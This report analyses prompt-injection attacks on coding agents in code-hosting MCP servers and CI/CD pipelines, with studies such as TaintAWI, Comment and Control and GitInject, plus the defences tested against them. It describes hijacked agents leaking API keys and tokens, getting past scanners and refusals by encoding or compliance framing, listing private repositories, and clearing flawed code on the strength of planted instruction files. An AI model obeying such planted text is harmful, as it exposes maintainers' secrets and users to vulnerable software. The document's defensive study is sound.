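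Limiting an agent's token to one repository is a good defence, but not all the responsibility falls on users. In the Azure DevOps case, Microsoft left out a safeguard that it had applied elsewhere in the same server, and no user could see the omission from outside. Some work also needs broader access. For example, a company may need to change a public library and the private product that depends on it at the same time, which an agent couldn't do in a single session with a token for one repository.

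### Restrictions the official servers offer

By autumn 2026, all three services let users reduce the set of tools, but they differed on the other restrictions:

| Restriction | GitHub | GitLab | Azure DevOps, hosted |
|---|---|---|---|
| One repository per session | Through a fine-grained token, with no separate server setting announced | None announced | None announced |
| Read-only tools | Optional | None announced | Optional |
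| Hiding text by outside contributors | Optional, for public repositories | None announced | None announced |
| Choosing which tools to load | By group or single tool | By group | By group or single tool |

Invariant proposes limiting an agent to one repository per session. Separate software between the agent and the MCP server would compare the repository named in each tool call with those named earlier, and block the call if they differ. In the Pacman demonstration, the agent would have read the planted issue and then failed to open any private repository. An equivalent rule for projects would have stopped the Azure DevOps attack at its first step, running a pipeline in another project.

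Invariant, which sells the software that enforces this rule, argues that ordinary tokens are too rigid. But for a task that involves one repository, a fine-grained token is the stronger choice because GitHub checks it on every request, including any the agent sends from a shell. Invariant's rule applies only to the tool calls it lists. Neither measure stops an attacker from tampering with the one repository the agent may change.

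The GitHub MCP server has a read-only mode, which Classmethod's *Use GitHub MCP in Read-only mode* (2026) presents as an option for people who don't want to grant write permissions. Microsoft offers the same for its hosted server. An agent in this mode can still read private data, but it can't publish it through that server. Another tool, such as a browser or a shell with its own credentials, may still let the agent publish the data. The restriction has little effect on code review, because the agent can show its comments to the developer, who then posts the useful ones.

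Microsoft's hosted server became generally available in August 2026, but according to InfoQ's *Azure DevOps Remote MCP Server Reaches GA* (2026), Claude Code, Claude Desktop, ChatGPT and Cursor could not connect to it. Their users still had to use the local server, the one Manifold tested. A start-up option limits which groups of tools the local server loads. In April, Microsoft (2026) announced labels that mark tools on the hosted server as read-only or destructive, which give the model information about a tool but don't themselves prevent a call.

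**Hiding outside contributors' text.** In lockdown mode, the GitHub server checks whether the author of an issue, pull request or comment has push access, meaning permission to change the repository's code. If an issue's author lacks it, the agent receives an error instead of the text. If the issue's author has push access but some commenters don't, the server leaves out their comments.

In its December 2025 announcement, GitHub said that lockdown mode affects tools that read one issue or pull request, but did not include tools that list or search many. The omission matters because Invariant's agent had found the planted text by going through a list. GitHub has since described the mode more broadly as covering issues, pull requests, comments and discussions. Developers who rely on it can test whether it covers lists by filing an issue from a second account and asking the agent to list all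 open issues.

Lockdown mode also relies on the server identifying each author's access correctly. Aikido, a security company, recorded a flaw in versions up to 1.0.2 that could let malicious users bypass the filter. A second flaw affected servers that several people share. GitLab's *CVE-2026-48529* (2026) explains that the server ran its lockdown checks with the credentials of whoever had connected first. According to Docker's *CVE-2026-48529*, the server could pass an outsider's text to the model if a later user's access to a repository differed from the first user's. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-52644* recommends updating to version 1.1.2.

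Even when it works, lockdown mode would not have stopped an attack like Manifold's, because that attacker had write access. GitHub's version doesn't filter private repositories. It also keeps the agent from seeing genuine reports submitted by the public. The small shop's agent, for example, would not receive the customer's report about the rounding error. The developer would have to read the report and describe the bug in a new issue, which takes a few minutes and leaves out the stranger's refund request.

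A developer can handle public issues in one session, with a token for the public repository, and work on private code in another that reads nothing from outsiders. Starting a new chat with the same token isn't enough, because an agent that reads a public issue there can still open private code. The sessions also need separate working folders, since an instruction file that an agent writes during public work could influence a later session. None of the three services has announced a feature that sets this up, so the developer has to maintain two configurations.

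Loading fewer tools limits what an attacker can do, though GitHub promotes its tool selection mainly as a way to save space in the prompt. A user who only needs to read files and pull requests can load two tools instead of the 27 in the corresponding groups. For Azure DevOps, The Hacker News recommends leaving the tools for running pipelines, reading wikis and posting comments out of code review. Without those tools, an agent could not have carried out any of the three steps in Manifold's test through the MCP server.

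Teams that have already used agents for review can search the agents' logs for the same three actions and check open pull requests for hidden HTML comments.

GitLab leaves its wiki tools off until a user turns them on, but it enables a group of tools called duo_agent_platform by default. These tools let an agent start a second agent, which runs in a GitLab pipeline job, and approve or reject the action that the second agent proposes when it pauses for a decision. GitLab intends the user to make this decision, but if the first agent has followed a planted instruction and runs tools without asking, it could approve the action itself. Developers who don't use these tools can turn the group off.

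## Build pipelines: from a stranger's comment to the job's secrets

Continuous integration and continuous delivery (CI/CD) pipelines build, test and release software automatically when something happens in a repository. GitHub's pipeline service is GitHub Actions. Many projects now run a coding agent in their pipeline to label new issues or review pull requests. The agent can start as soon as a stranger posts something, with no developer present to approve its tool calls. It often runs in the same environment as credentials that the maintainers stored for the project.

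### How a GitHub Actions run works

Suppose the small shop wants every new issue in its public repository labeled, for example as "bug" or "question". A developer writes a workflow, a text file in the repository's .github/workflows folder that specifies an event and the work to do when it occurs. This workflow runs when someone opens an issue. Others run when someone opens a pull request or posts a comment, at a set time, or when a maintainer starts them by hand.

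When a customer opens an issue, GitHub starts the workflow. A workflow has one or more jobs, and each job runs on a runner, usually a temporary virtual machine. The job runs a list of steps in order. Each step either runs shell commands or calls an action, a reusable component that somebody else may have written. One job can pass its results to another.

The workflow can also copy details of the event into its steps. The developer writes a placeholder for the issue's title, and GitHub replaces it with whatever the customer typed. Before AI agents existed, attackers abused these placeholders by typing shell commands into a title, which a workflow then pasted into one of its own commands.

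A job can hold two kinds of credential. GitHub creates an access token for each job, called GITHUB_TOKEN, which lets the job act on the repository and stops working when the job ends. The workflow file can limit the token's permissions, for example to reading code and editing issues. Maintainers can also store secrets in the repository's settings and have the workflow pass them to a job. Microsoft (2026) lists cloud credentials, package publishing tokens and API keys for outside services among what a runner may receive. Stored secrets are usually more useful to an attacker than the job's token, because many of them work until somebody replaces them. An attacker who steals a publishing token can also attack everyone who installs the project's software.

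### Why forks get special treatment

Anyone can copy a public repository into their own account, change the copy (a fork) and open a pull request to the original project. If the project tests every pull request automatically, its runner will execute whatever code a stranger submits. By default, GitHub therefore withholds the project's secrets and gives the job a read-only token when a pull request from a fork starts a workflow through the pull_request event.

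Some useful jobs can't work under that rule. For instance, a job that posts a comment on each contribution needs a token with write access. GitHub offers a second event for these jobs, `pull_request_target`. It uses the project's own version of the workflow file, which the contributor can't change, and it can give the job secrets and a write token. This is reasonably safe if the job only handles the contribution as data, but dangerous if it downloads and runs the contributor's code.

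When the job runs an agent, the contributor no longer needs to get any code executed. The agent reads the pull request's title and description, and text there may be enough to redirect its tools. Issues and comments don't come from forks, so a workflow triggered by them can have access to the project's secrets regardless of who wrote the text. If the project is public, an attacker can also prepare by reading its workflow files to see which agent it runs and with which tools and settings.

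### From prompt to agent, and from prompt to script

*Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes two paths by which a stranger's text can take effect. In prompt-to-agent injection, the text enters an agent's prompt, and the agent uses its tools to do what the stranger wants. In prompt-to-script injection, the text influences what a model writes, and an ordinary script later acts on that output. The second path needs no agent, only a model that can return text and a script with permissions that trusts its output.

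Their main example comes from the repository of OpenAI's Codex and contains both paths. A first job put the title and body of each new issue into a prompt that asked Codex to choose labels and return them in a structured list. A setting allowed any GitHub user to trigger this job. A second job then read the list and ran a command that added each label to the issue. Text in the issue could steer Codex while it worked or influence the list that the second job used. OpenAI acknowledged the report.

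Wrong labels do little harm, but the same design can cause more serious problems. In an example workflow from Google for its Gemini agent, the model returned both the labels and the number of the issue to put them on. The script checked the labels but not whether the number belonged to one of the issues submitted to the model, so one malicious issue could change the labels on another. A GitHub template for summarising new issues had a more serious flaw. It pasted the model's summary into a shell command, where certain punctuation could cause the rest of the summary to run as commands. GitHub corrected the template in late February 2026, but Wang and colleagues still found 93 workflows that had copied the old version, because correcting the template did not update existing copies.

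### How many workflows are exposed

Of the 1,033 AI-related actions that the researchers could analyse, only 21 let a workflow's author control which users may trigger the model. The researchers then collected 13,392 workflows that call such actions, from 10,792 repositories, and built a tool called TaintAWI to examine them. It uses taint analysis, which marks every value an outsider can write and follows it through the program. TaintAWI follows marked text into a prompt, treats the model's output as marked too, and continues through later steps and jobs. Finally, it discards any path that an effective check on the user's identity would block.

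TaintAWI flagged 519 workflows. The researchers reviewed each one by hand and confirmed 496, about 3.7% of all the workflows examined. Of these, 343 had not been reported before. Others had already reported the remaining 153, which were still unfixed.

The confirmed cases are workflows in which a stranger's text can reach something sensitive. The researchers didn't attack them, and a model might refuse the planted instruction, so an attack would not necessarily succeed in every case. GitInject, a separate project, did run attacks on live repositories. TaintAWI also misses some cases. The researchers checked 400 warnings that only other scanners had raised and found that 13 were real.

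The danger was very uneven across actions. Comparing the confirmed cases with the number of workflows that use each action gives these rates:

| Action | Workflows using it | Confirmed cases | Share | Built-in control over who may trigger it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's claude-code-action | 5,212 | 13 | 0.2% | Yes |
| OpenAI's codex-action | 492 | 14 | 2.8% | Yes |
| Google's run-gemini-cli | 244 | 31 | 12.7% | No |
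| GitHub's ai-inference | 795 | 393 | 49.4% | No |

The two actions with a built-in control have much lower rates. Part of the gap arises because people often use ai-inference to summarise issues from the public, and many of them copied the flawed template, but the control clearly matters too. Before discarding blocked paths, TaintAWI had found 881 workflows in which a stranger's text could reach something sensitive, and effective checks protected 362 of them. In 306 of those, the only effective check came from the action, while in the other 56 the workflow's own authors had written one. A safe default in a popular action therefore protects far more projects than advice to each maintainer.

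According to the security company GMO Flatt Security, Anthropic's action uses a token with broad permissions unless the maintainer supplies another. To compensate, the action does not start for users who cannot write to the repository. But a maintainer can start the agent on an issue that a stranger wrote, which puts the stranger's text into the prompt. TaintAWI would count such a workflow as guarded, so the study's numbers don't capture this gap.

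Reporting the flaws was difficult. The researchers prioritized 187 previously unknown cases in projects that showed signs of use. For 102 of these, they found no private way to contact the maintainers, so they asked for one before giving any details. They formally reported the other 85 and received 26 responses. Maintainers accepted or fixed 24 cases.

In 391 of the 496 confirmed cases, the attacker's influence could reach an operation that changes something on GitHub, such as a label or comment. In 307, it could reach a shell or another tool. Only four involved a direct network connection elsewhere, but an attacker can collect a secret without one.

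### Comment and Control

In December 2025 the security company Aikido published cases, which it called PromptPwnd, in which malicious issues and pull requests reached pipeline agents that could run commands or edit the repository. According to Wang and colleagues, the possible results included leaked secrets. In April 2026 the security researcher Aonan Guan, working with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, showed that one method worked against agents from three vendors. ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026) reproduces his account. "Comment and control" is a play on "command and control", the outside server from which an attacker usually directs a compromised machine. Guan needed no such server because both the instructions and the secrets travelled through GitHub.

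His first target was Claude Code Security Review, an Anthropic action that checks pull requests for security flaws. It copied the pull request's title into the prompt unfiltered. It also placed no limits on the agent's tools and let the agent's process inherit all the job's environment variables, including the credentials. Guan opened a pull request whose title contained instructions to run commands that would reveal those variables. The agent reported the output as a security finding, and the action posted the report as a comment containing an Anthropic API key and a GitHub token. The output also appeared in the job's log, which maintainers seldom read.

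The researchers attacked Google's Gemini action with an issue and a series of comments on it. The agent replied with a public comment containing its Gemini API key.

GitHub's Copilot agent was harder to attack, and it gives the best evidence about defences. A developer assigns it an issue, and it writes a pull request in response. Guan hid his instructions in an HTML comment, so the developer who assigned the issue saw only a harmless request. GitHub had added three protections around the agent at run time:

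- A filter removed sensitive variables from the shell in which the agent's commands ran. But the program that had started the shell still held them, as did the MCP server, and a command in the shell could inspect both.
- A scanner searched the agent's commits for strings that look like tokens. Encoding the tokens first was enough to pass it.
- A firewall blocked connections to unapproved addresses. It had to approve GitHub, because the agent's job is to push code there.

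The agent committed a file containing four encoded credentials, and Guan downloaded it from the pull request. The firewall worked as GitHub had designed it, but it allowed connections to GitHub, so the credentials could leave that way, as did the internal images that coding agents uploaded there. Limiting what the agent may write to GitHub would help more, as would running it in a job that holds no credentials worth stealing.

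Guan notes that GitHub by default withholds secrets from pull requests that come from forks, so an outsider could use the attack on the security reviewer only if a project had chosen to expose its secrets, for example through pull_request_target. The Copilot attack required a developer to assign the issue to Copilot. The account gives no success rates, although an attacker can usually open another issue in a public repository and try again.

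Anthropic rated the first flaw 9.4 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard scale for the severity of software flaws, and paid Guan $100. It blocked the command he had used and expanded its warnings, but said the action was "not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". Guan objected that a different command would produce the same result, and that only a short list of permitted tools would prevent the attack. Google paid $1,337. GitHub first closed the Copilot report as a known issue, but reopened it after Guan used the product's own code to show that the filter existed to prevent this kind of theft. GitHub then paid $500, called the exposure a known limitation of the current design and said it was looking for ways to restrict it.

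### Secrets that stay in the agent's process

Microsoft found a closely related weakness in claude-code-action and reported it to Anthropic on 29 April 2026. Anthropic had foreseen that strangers might get the agent to run commands, so when a maintainer opened the action to users without write access, commands ran in a sandbox whose environment contained no credentials. But the file-reading tool ran in the agent's main process, outside the sandbox. Microsoft's researchers planted a request that led the agent to open a system file listing that process's environment variables and return the Anthropic API key.

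They also had to get the key past two checks. The model was likely to refuse to print an obvious credential, and GitHub masks strings that match known key formats. They got past both by presenting the task as a compliance review and having the model alter the key slightly. The attacker could then extract the key through a channel that the workflow's settings allowed, such as an issue comment or the job log.

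On 5 May, Anthropic released a fix in Claude Code 2.1.128, which refuses to read several sensitive system files. The fix closes this route, but the key is still in the process. Copilot's filter had the same shortcoming, because it removed the secrets from one child process's environment but left them in a neighbouring program. Any new tool added to such an agent could open another way to read the secrets.

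Microsoft tested the flaw in its own lab and reports no theft by this method. But it began the research after seeing people attempt injections against AI workflows in public repositories, including instructions hidden in HTML comments. One target was a copy of a large open-source documentation project, where a bot could search files, read them and open pull requests. Someone filed what looked like a feature request for "diagnostic telemetry", with steps for the bot to take. The bot added an invisible element to a documentation page that would have run a script in visitors' browsers and stolen their login sessions. Microsoft believes the person was using the copy to test payloads before trying them elsewhere.

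That attack needed no secret from the job, so hiding the credentials would not have prevented it. The harm would have begun only when a maintainer or an automatic rule merged the pull request, so a careful review of the proposed change could have prevented it.

### Novee's findings on the harness

Guan and Microsoft each found a route that a vendor had overlooked. Elad Meged of Novee Security, which develops agents for automated penetration testing, argues that such oversights result from how vendors build the software around the model. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* describes his attacks on the repositories of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in the vendors' default configurations. He presented the work at the Black Hat conference in August 2026.

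A typical attack starts with a tidy bug report that includes a few shell commands. The harness approves the commands because they only read information, and later posts the agent's answer publicly by default. Each decision looks reasonable on its own, but together they publish whatever the commands read. Meged calls prompt injection "just the delivery mechanism" and places the real vulnerability in these handoffs, where the harness is the security boundary if nobody checks each step.

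At Anthropic, according to eSecurity Planet, a single issue let an attacker run commands on the company's runner (remote code execution). The researchers could then read any file and steal GitHub and Anthropic credentials. Anthropic patched the flaw several times and eventually assigned it CVE-2026-54316. Meged says that each patch closed the specific hole, but he also learned from it where to look next. By the last round he was recovering secrets without contacting an outside server, writing anything or leaving a trace in the logs, so network monitoring and log searches would have missed the theft.

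Google's repository used the settings its documentation recommends for pipelines that handle untrusted text. But one restriction the operator had configured was not in force when the agent ran its commands. Google gave the flaw a CVSS score of 10.0, the maximum, and changed how Gemini CLI decides what to trust when no person is present. This was a breaking change, so some existing workflows would need new settings.

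The weakness at OpenAI was that several stages shared one working folder, so an agent in an early stage could write instructions into AGENTS.md that an agent in a later stage would load. OpenAI separated the stages in its own repository, but other companies that copied the multi-stage setup may still have the problem.

Meged proposes checking again at the point of use. Before publishing a result, software should check that it is fit for the public, even if an earlier step approved the command that produced it. This is sound engineering, and a vendor can build it without solving prompt injection. He goes too far in treating the injection as only a means of delivery, since the chain never starts if the model ignores the bug report's commands. But an attacker may get many attempts, and a vendor can test a rule in the harness far more reliably than a model's judgement.

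### The dispute over advisories

The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* criticised the handling of Comment and Control. The three companies, including Microsoft as the owner of GitHub, had paid Guan, but none had published an advisory or assigned a CVE number, so users of older versions did not know about the risk. Security teams rely on scanners that use these numbers to flag outdated software. A workflow can stay fixed to an old version of an action for years, and without a CVE number nothing prompts anyone to update it.

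The vendors have an argument, since users normally respond to a CVE number by installing a fixed version, and no version of an agent is immune to planted instructions. An advisory that implied the danger was over could mislead people. GitHub regarded the Copilot problem as a design limitation, and Anthropic responded mainly with documentation about safe use.

Still, Anthropic did change its code, and users of the old code had reason to know. CVE numbers can also cover flaws that lie purely in a project's configuration. Two projects that Wang and colleagues notified, nnU-Net and XTuner, received CVE numbers for mistakes in their own workflows. By August the vendors had moved in this direction, at least for Novee's findings, for which Anthropic issued a CVE number and Google published an advisory. Meged also objects to paying for one bypass at a time, because a company can reward each finding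 generously and treat it as closed while the underlying weakness remains.

### Taking the credentials out of the job

In March 2026, about a month before Guan published his attacks, GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) described its Agentic Workflows system, which was designed on the assumption that an attacker may control the agent. The system runs the agent in its own container and keeps the credentials in others. The agent sends its model requests to a proxy, which adds the API key. A separate container holds the GitHub token and runs the GitHub MCP server, which the agent reaches through a gateway. A firewall controls the agent's other connections.

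An overview by the developer site htekdev adds that the agent cannot make changes itself. The system stores each comment or edit the agent proposes as a structured record, and fixed filters and a second AI model check it. Separate jobs, each with only the permissions it needs, then make the changes that pass.

This design addresses the weakness common to Guan's and Microsoft's attacks, because the agent's environment contains no model key or GitHub token for it to find. The review of proposed writes also covers the one channel that Copilot's firewall had to leave open. That review is weaker protection than keeping secrets out of the environment, since it must recognise bad content, and encoded secrets have passed such filters before. GitHub also acknowledges that coding agents need compilers, scripts and much of the repository to be useful, and that everything the designers add to the container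 gives an attacker more to work with.

Maintainers get these protections only if they use Agentic Workflows. An agent in an ordinary workflow has whatever credentials and network access the author gave it. For a narrow task, though, a maintainer can achieve much of the same separation by hand. The shop's labelling workflow could have two jobs:

| | First job | Second job |
|---|---|---|
| Work | A model reads the issue and suggests a label | A short script applies the label |
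| Reads the stranger's text | Yes | No |
| Tools available to the model | None | No model in this job |
| Permission on the repository | None | Edit issues |
| Stored secrets | The model's API key only | None |

The script accepts a suggestion only if it exactly matches one of the shop's existing labels. It takes the issue's number from GitHub's record of the event, never from the model, which avoids the mistake in Google's example. The model also has no tool it could use to look for its own API key. A stranger who takes complete control of the model can therefore only put the wrong label on their own issue.

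Wang and colleagues recommend strict checks of this kind on a model's output. They also suggest giving an agent only the issue's number and letting it fetch the text with a restricted command, so that the stranger's words aren't mixed with the maintainer's instructions. This is a smaller improvement, because the agent still reads those words. They don't count a line in the prompt telling the model to ignore injections as a defense, because the model under attack has to interpret that line too. Microsoft advises maintainers to include such a line, but only as an extra layer that stops simple attempts. It also recommends a separate key for each workflow, with alerts for use from unfamiliar addresses, so that the owner can notice a theft and cancel one key without stopping every other job.

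An agent that reviews code or fixes bugs needs more access. It has to open files and often run tests, which may execute a contributor's code. The job that runs it still doesn't need publishing tokens or cloud keys, and the agent can propose changes without permission to merge them. If a maintainer has to start the agent on a stranger's issue, they can find any hidden comments by reading the raw text first.

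## Pipeline attacks and defences tested on live repositories

In *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) repeatedly attacked real GitHub workflows under fixed conditions, then tried the attacks again with defences in place. Wang and colleagues counted exposed workflows without attacking them, and Guan attacked working agents but did not report success rates.

### How a test runs

For each test, the researchers' software creates a new public repository on GitHub and adds a workflow, source code and the secrets the workflow needs. It then opens the pull request or issue that contains the attack. GitHub starts the workflow as it would for any project, and the agent works on a real runner with a real token. When the job ends, the software records the outcome and deletes the repository.

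The researchers devised eleven attacks and tested them on workflows for four agents: Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and Cline, an open-source coding agent. The attacks try to steal a credential, get a reviewer to overlook a flaw, list the owner's private repositories or run up the owner's bill. Some don't apply to every agent. The researchers tried 23 combinations of attack and workflow, with five runs for each model. Of these combinations, 15 worked against at least one model. Every agent was vulnerable to at least one attack.

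The software decides whether a theft has succeeded by checking the repository itself, for example for a token in a public comment, so a hijacked agent can't change the result by misreporting what it did. Attacks that make an agent overlook a flaw leave no such trace, because they succeed when the review doesn't mention the flaw. For those attacks, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview compared each review with a written rubric. The researchers also read every verdict themselves, which matters because that model was one of those under attack.

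### Why simulated pipelines give the wrong answer

Many earlier tests of agent security simulate the agent's tools, so when the model asks to run a command, the test program returns a prepared answer. Isbarov and colleagues rebuilt ten pipeline tasks in three such simulators, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ToolEmu, and compared the results with live runs. All three simulators could represent 69 combinations of attack, model and user request. In fourteen of these, the attack worked live. AgentDojo recorded ten of the fourteen (71.4%) as failures, and the other two missed all fourteen.

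One cause is a file that exists only on a real runner. Workflows usually begin with GitHub's checkout action, which copies the repository onto the runner and, by default, saves the job's token in a Git settings file for later steps to use. An agent that follows an instruction to print the setting that holds the token will reveal it on a live runner, but in the simulators it gets an empty reply, so the attack counts as a failure.

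Simulators also raise false alarms. Two of the ten tasks succeed in simulation but fail live, because the real sandbox removes the token from the shell's environment and blocks connections to outside addresses. The researchers also nearly reported an attack that they later dropped because it did not work for outsiders. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had suggested planting instructions in the error message of a failing test, so that an agent repairing the build would move a release tag, the label that marks a published version, to unreviewed code. The attack worked in all five attempts from the repository owner's account, but the workflow never started from an outsider's fork, because GitHub omits a detail about forks that the workflow checks for.

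The 71.4% figure does not measure AgentDojo's general reliability. Its developers did not build it to reproduce a pipeline, as Isbarov and colleagues acknowledge, and six of the ten tasks depend on files or credentials found only on a real runner. But a company that relied on a simulator to approve its review bot would have missed most of the attacks that worked.

### The same request by two routes

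A contributor can put instructions in a pull request's description, which the workflow copies into the prompt as user content. Current models often treat such text as untrusted. The contributor can also add an instruction file, such as CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md or GEMINI.md, to the proposed changes. When the workflow checks out the pull request, it puts that file in the agent's working folder, and the harness loads it as guidance from the project's operator before the review begins. The file therefore takes effect while the pull request is still waiting for review, whereas Ghostcommit needed a project to accept its instruction file first.

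This table shows how many attacks succeeded by each route. It leaves out the Cline workflow and the attack on the owner's bill.

| Model | Text in a pull request or issue | Instruction file in a pull request |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
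| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

Six of the nine models refused every instruction in the text of a pull request or issue, while seven obeyed both instruction files. A paired test on Gemini isolates the effect of where the request is placed. The researchers asked the agent to recover its own API key from a neighbouring process, much as Guan had done with Copilot. Across the three Gemini models, the request failed in all fifteen runs when it was in the description and succeeded in all fifteen when it was in GEMINI.md.

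Lucky wording doesn't explain the difference either. Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote each of two attacks ten times per route, and the researchers ran every version once against Claude Sonnet 4.5. All twenty file versions worked, and all twenty description versions failed.

Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both file attacks, although older models from the same vendors had followed the injected instructions. But Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the most capable Gemini model tested, followed the instructions in both files. Isbarov and colleagues consider two attacks per model too few to establish a trend, and they can't tell whether training, capability or the harness's general instructions account for the different results.

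Some of these models already have successors. The researchers used Opus 4.8 for paraphrasing, and it is newer than the Opus model they attacked. Anthropic's setup guide, *Claude Code GitHub Actions*, now uses Claude Sonnet 5 as its example of a model to select, and GPT-5.5 has followed GPT-5.4. The results in the table can't predict how any of these newer models would respond.

### Who could use the file route

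The tests assume a pipeline that automatically reviews every outside contribution, which many projects don't have. By default, Anthropic limits who can start its action, and GitHub withholds secrets from pull requests from forks. An outsider therefore needs either a project that has relaxed these defaults or a maintainer who mentions @claude on the outsider's pull request.

The Gemini results depend on a similar condition. Google's example workflow starts on the pull_request event, which would have withheld the API key from workflows triggered by a fork. The researchers changed the trigger to pull_request_target, an option that Google documents with a security warning.

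Anthropic has already blocked a closely related attack. NIST's *CVE-2026-47751 Detail*, a July 2026 entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes how earlier versions of the Claude action started any MCP server listed in the pull request's .mcp.json file. An attacker could use this to run code on the runner and steal the workflow's secrets once a maintainer or an automatic trigger started Claude. Since version 1.0.74, the action restores .mcp.json and the .claude folder from the pull request's target branch before Claude Code starts.

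The entry doesn't mention CLAUDE.md, the file used in the GitInject attacks, but the same remedy would suit it well. The agent would follow the project's existing guidance and see the contributor's version only as a change to review.

Other platforms load instruction files in the same way. Isbarov and colleagues wrote a Claude Code review workflow for GitLab and another for Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data, and tried two attacks on each. The attacks carried over to these workflows, although one route had a different outcome on Hugging Face than on GitHub and GitLab. The researchers did not test GitLab's own agent, Bitbucket, Jenkins or runners that companies operate themselves.

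### Leading a reviewer to overlook a flaw

An attacker may want only a favourable review from the runner. In the researchers' example, a pull request adds protection against cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious website makes a visitor's browser submit a form to another site where the visitor is logged in. The usual protection puts a secret token in each genuine form, and the server checks that the token comes back unchanged.

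The new code contains a deliberate flaw in that check. It uses an ordinary comparison, which stops at the first byte that differs, so a guess takes very slightly longer to reject when more of its opening bytes are right. An attacker who can measure the delay can work out the token one byte at a time. For a 32-byte token, this takes at most 8,192 guesses (256 for each byte), although there are 2^256 possible values. Network delays vary, so a real attacker would have to repeat many of the measurements. A comment beside the line falsely describes the comparison as safe against this attack.

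The pull request also adds a CLAUDE.md file with instructions not to flag comparisons of this kind and a claim that a separate security team checks them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 complied in every run. In one review, Claude wrote that the code handled token comparison appropriately, and it raised only points unrelated to security. When the researchers removed the instruction file, Claude found the flaw.

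Most pipeline defences have nothing to detect here, because the agent runs no suspicious command, reads no secret and contacts no outside address. The instruction is also hard to recognise as hostile, since real teams divide up reviews in this way. The damage comes later, if someone merges the code because the review looked clean.

Stronger models make this harder but still possible, even when the attacker controls only the description. In GitInject, a fake internal audit notice in the description persuaded GPT-4o mini and both Gemini Flash models, but none of the Claude models. Melo, Fogliato and colleagues (2026) tested the same idea on a much larger scale in *SEVRA-BENCH*. They reversed real security fixes to restore the original vulnerabilities and submitted each reversal with a misleading explanation. Eight review agents, whose instructions did not mention security, then had to approve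 or reject about 1,000 of these pull requests.

Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 were the most robust. The weaker agents did worst when the description relied on something they could not check. For example, they rejected fewer than 35% of the pull requests when the description cited an earlier approval or a compatibility problem in other software. GLM-5, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, rejected one change for removing security features "under false pretenses", then accepted identical code when the description cited a previous review. Agents caught false claims more often when the code itself contradicted them, such as when a description mentioned new tests that the pull request did not contain.

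The rates don't apply to pull requests in general, because Melo and colleagues kept only cases that Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4-nano had approved in a first round. Both models were also among the eight in the final test, so the selection biases the results against them. On the other hand, attackers could not revise the description and try again after a rejection.

They advise having the agent list the description's claims and check each one against the code, tests and project history. Withholding the description may work better for security review. Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agrees Too Much*, found that removing such text before the review restored detection in every case where it had misled the reviewer. A reviewer without the description can't judge whether a change does what its author intended, so a project might run one review with the text and one without.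 Neither checking the description nor withholding it helps if the misleading guidance comes from an instruction file.

### Two attacks that only need a comment or a long description

The Cline workflow let anyone start the agent by mentioning @cline in a comment on an issue. The researchers wrote an issue asking for a list of the owner's private repositories and made it look like a routine diagnostic request. The agent, running on GPT-4o mini, included the list in its reply in all five runs. Claude and Gemini refused the same request in their own workflows. Restricting the trigger to project members would have stopped strangers from starting Cline.

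The attack that runs up the owner's bill worked on all four agents, including Claude Code with Opus 4.7, which had resisted every other attack. The attacker fills the description up to GitHub's limit of 65,536 characters, about 22,100 tokens, and gets the agent to write a very long answer. At the prices the researchers used, the input costs about $0.11 and a 32,000-token answer costs $0.80. The actual cost came to $1.11 because Claude's action resends the conversation at every turn.

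Even a refusal cost $0.32, and a hundred such pull requests would cost the owner between $32 and $111 if GitHub did not slow them down. That is only a nuisance for most companies, but it might matter to a volunteer project. The models' resistance to injection helps little, because the pull request only gives the agent more of its normal work. A workflow can check the length of the description before it calls the model, but this would also reject some genuine pull requests with long descriptions.

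### What the defences cost in usefulness

The researchers tested the defences against the nine attacks that come through a pull request. They also gave the agents five ordinary tasks, such as finding a vulnerability, confirming that a fix works and noticing outdated documentation. A defence that stops every attack by making the reviewer useless would do badly on these tasks.

| Configuration | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks |
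|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 9 of 9 | Starting point |
| Checkout does not save the token | 6 of 9 | No loss |
| Three-part combination | 2 of 9 | 4 of 5 worked |
| The combination plus an author filter | 0 of 9 | 3 of 5 worked |

**Not saving the token.** A maintainer can keep the job's token out of the Git settings file by setting the checkout action's persist-credentials option to false. Isbarov and colleagues recommend this one-line change for every repository that uses the action, with or without an AI agent. Later steps that push code may then need to receive the token explicitly. The setting protects only that copy of the token. The agent's API key is still in the agent's process, and a misleading instruction file still works.

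Stronger defences restrict what the agent can do or read. A maintainer can remove the agent's shell, or at least the commands that search and print files, a restriction that blocked the credential thefts in the experiments. However, a reviewing agent that has to run the project's tests can't work under this restriction. The maintainer can also delete instruction files from the checkout or reject pull requests that change them, but genuine updates to the project's guidance then have to be made another way.

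A filter based on file names will also go out of date. Gemini CLI can load commands from TOML files in the repository, and Claude's action supports custom tools written in Python and TypeScript. The researchers did not test these as attack routes, but a filter for Markdown files would let them through. Vendors decide which files their agents trust and keep adding to the list, so a maintainer would have to recheck the list with each release.

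The three-part combination eliminated seven of the nine attacks but also prevented one of the five ordinary tasks. It is probably the best trade-off in the table for a project that wants automatic reviews of outside contributions. Removing credentials, tools and instruction files still leaves the description in the prompt, where an attacker can argue for a bad change or ask for an endless answer.

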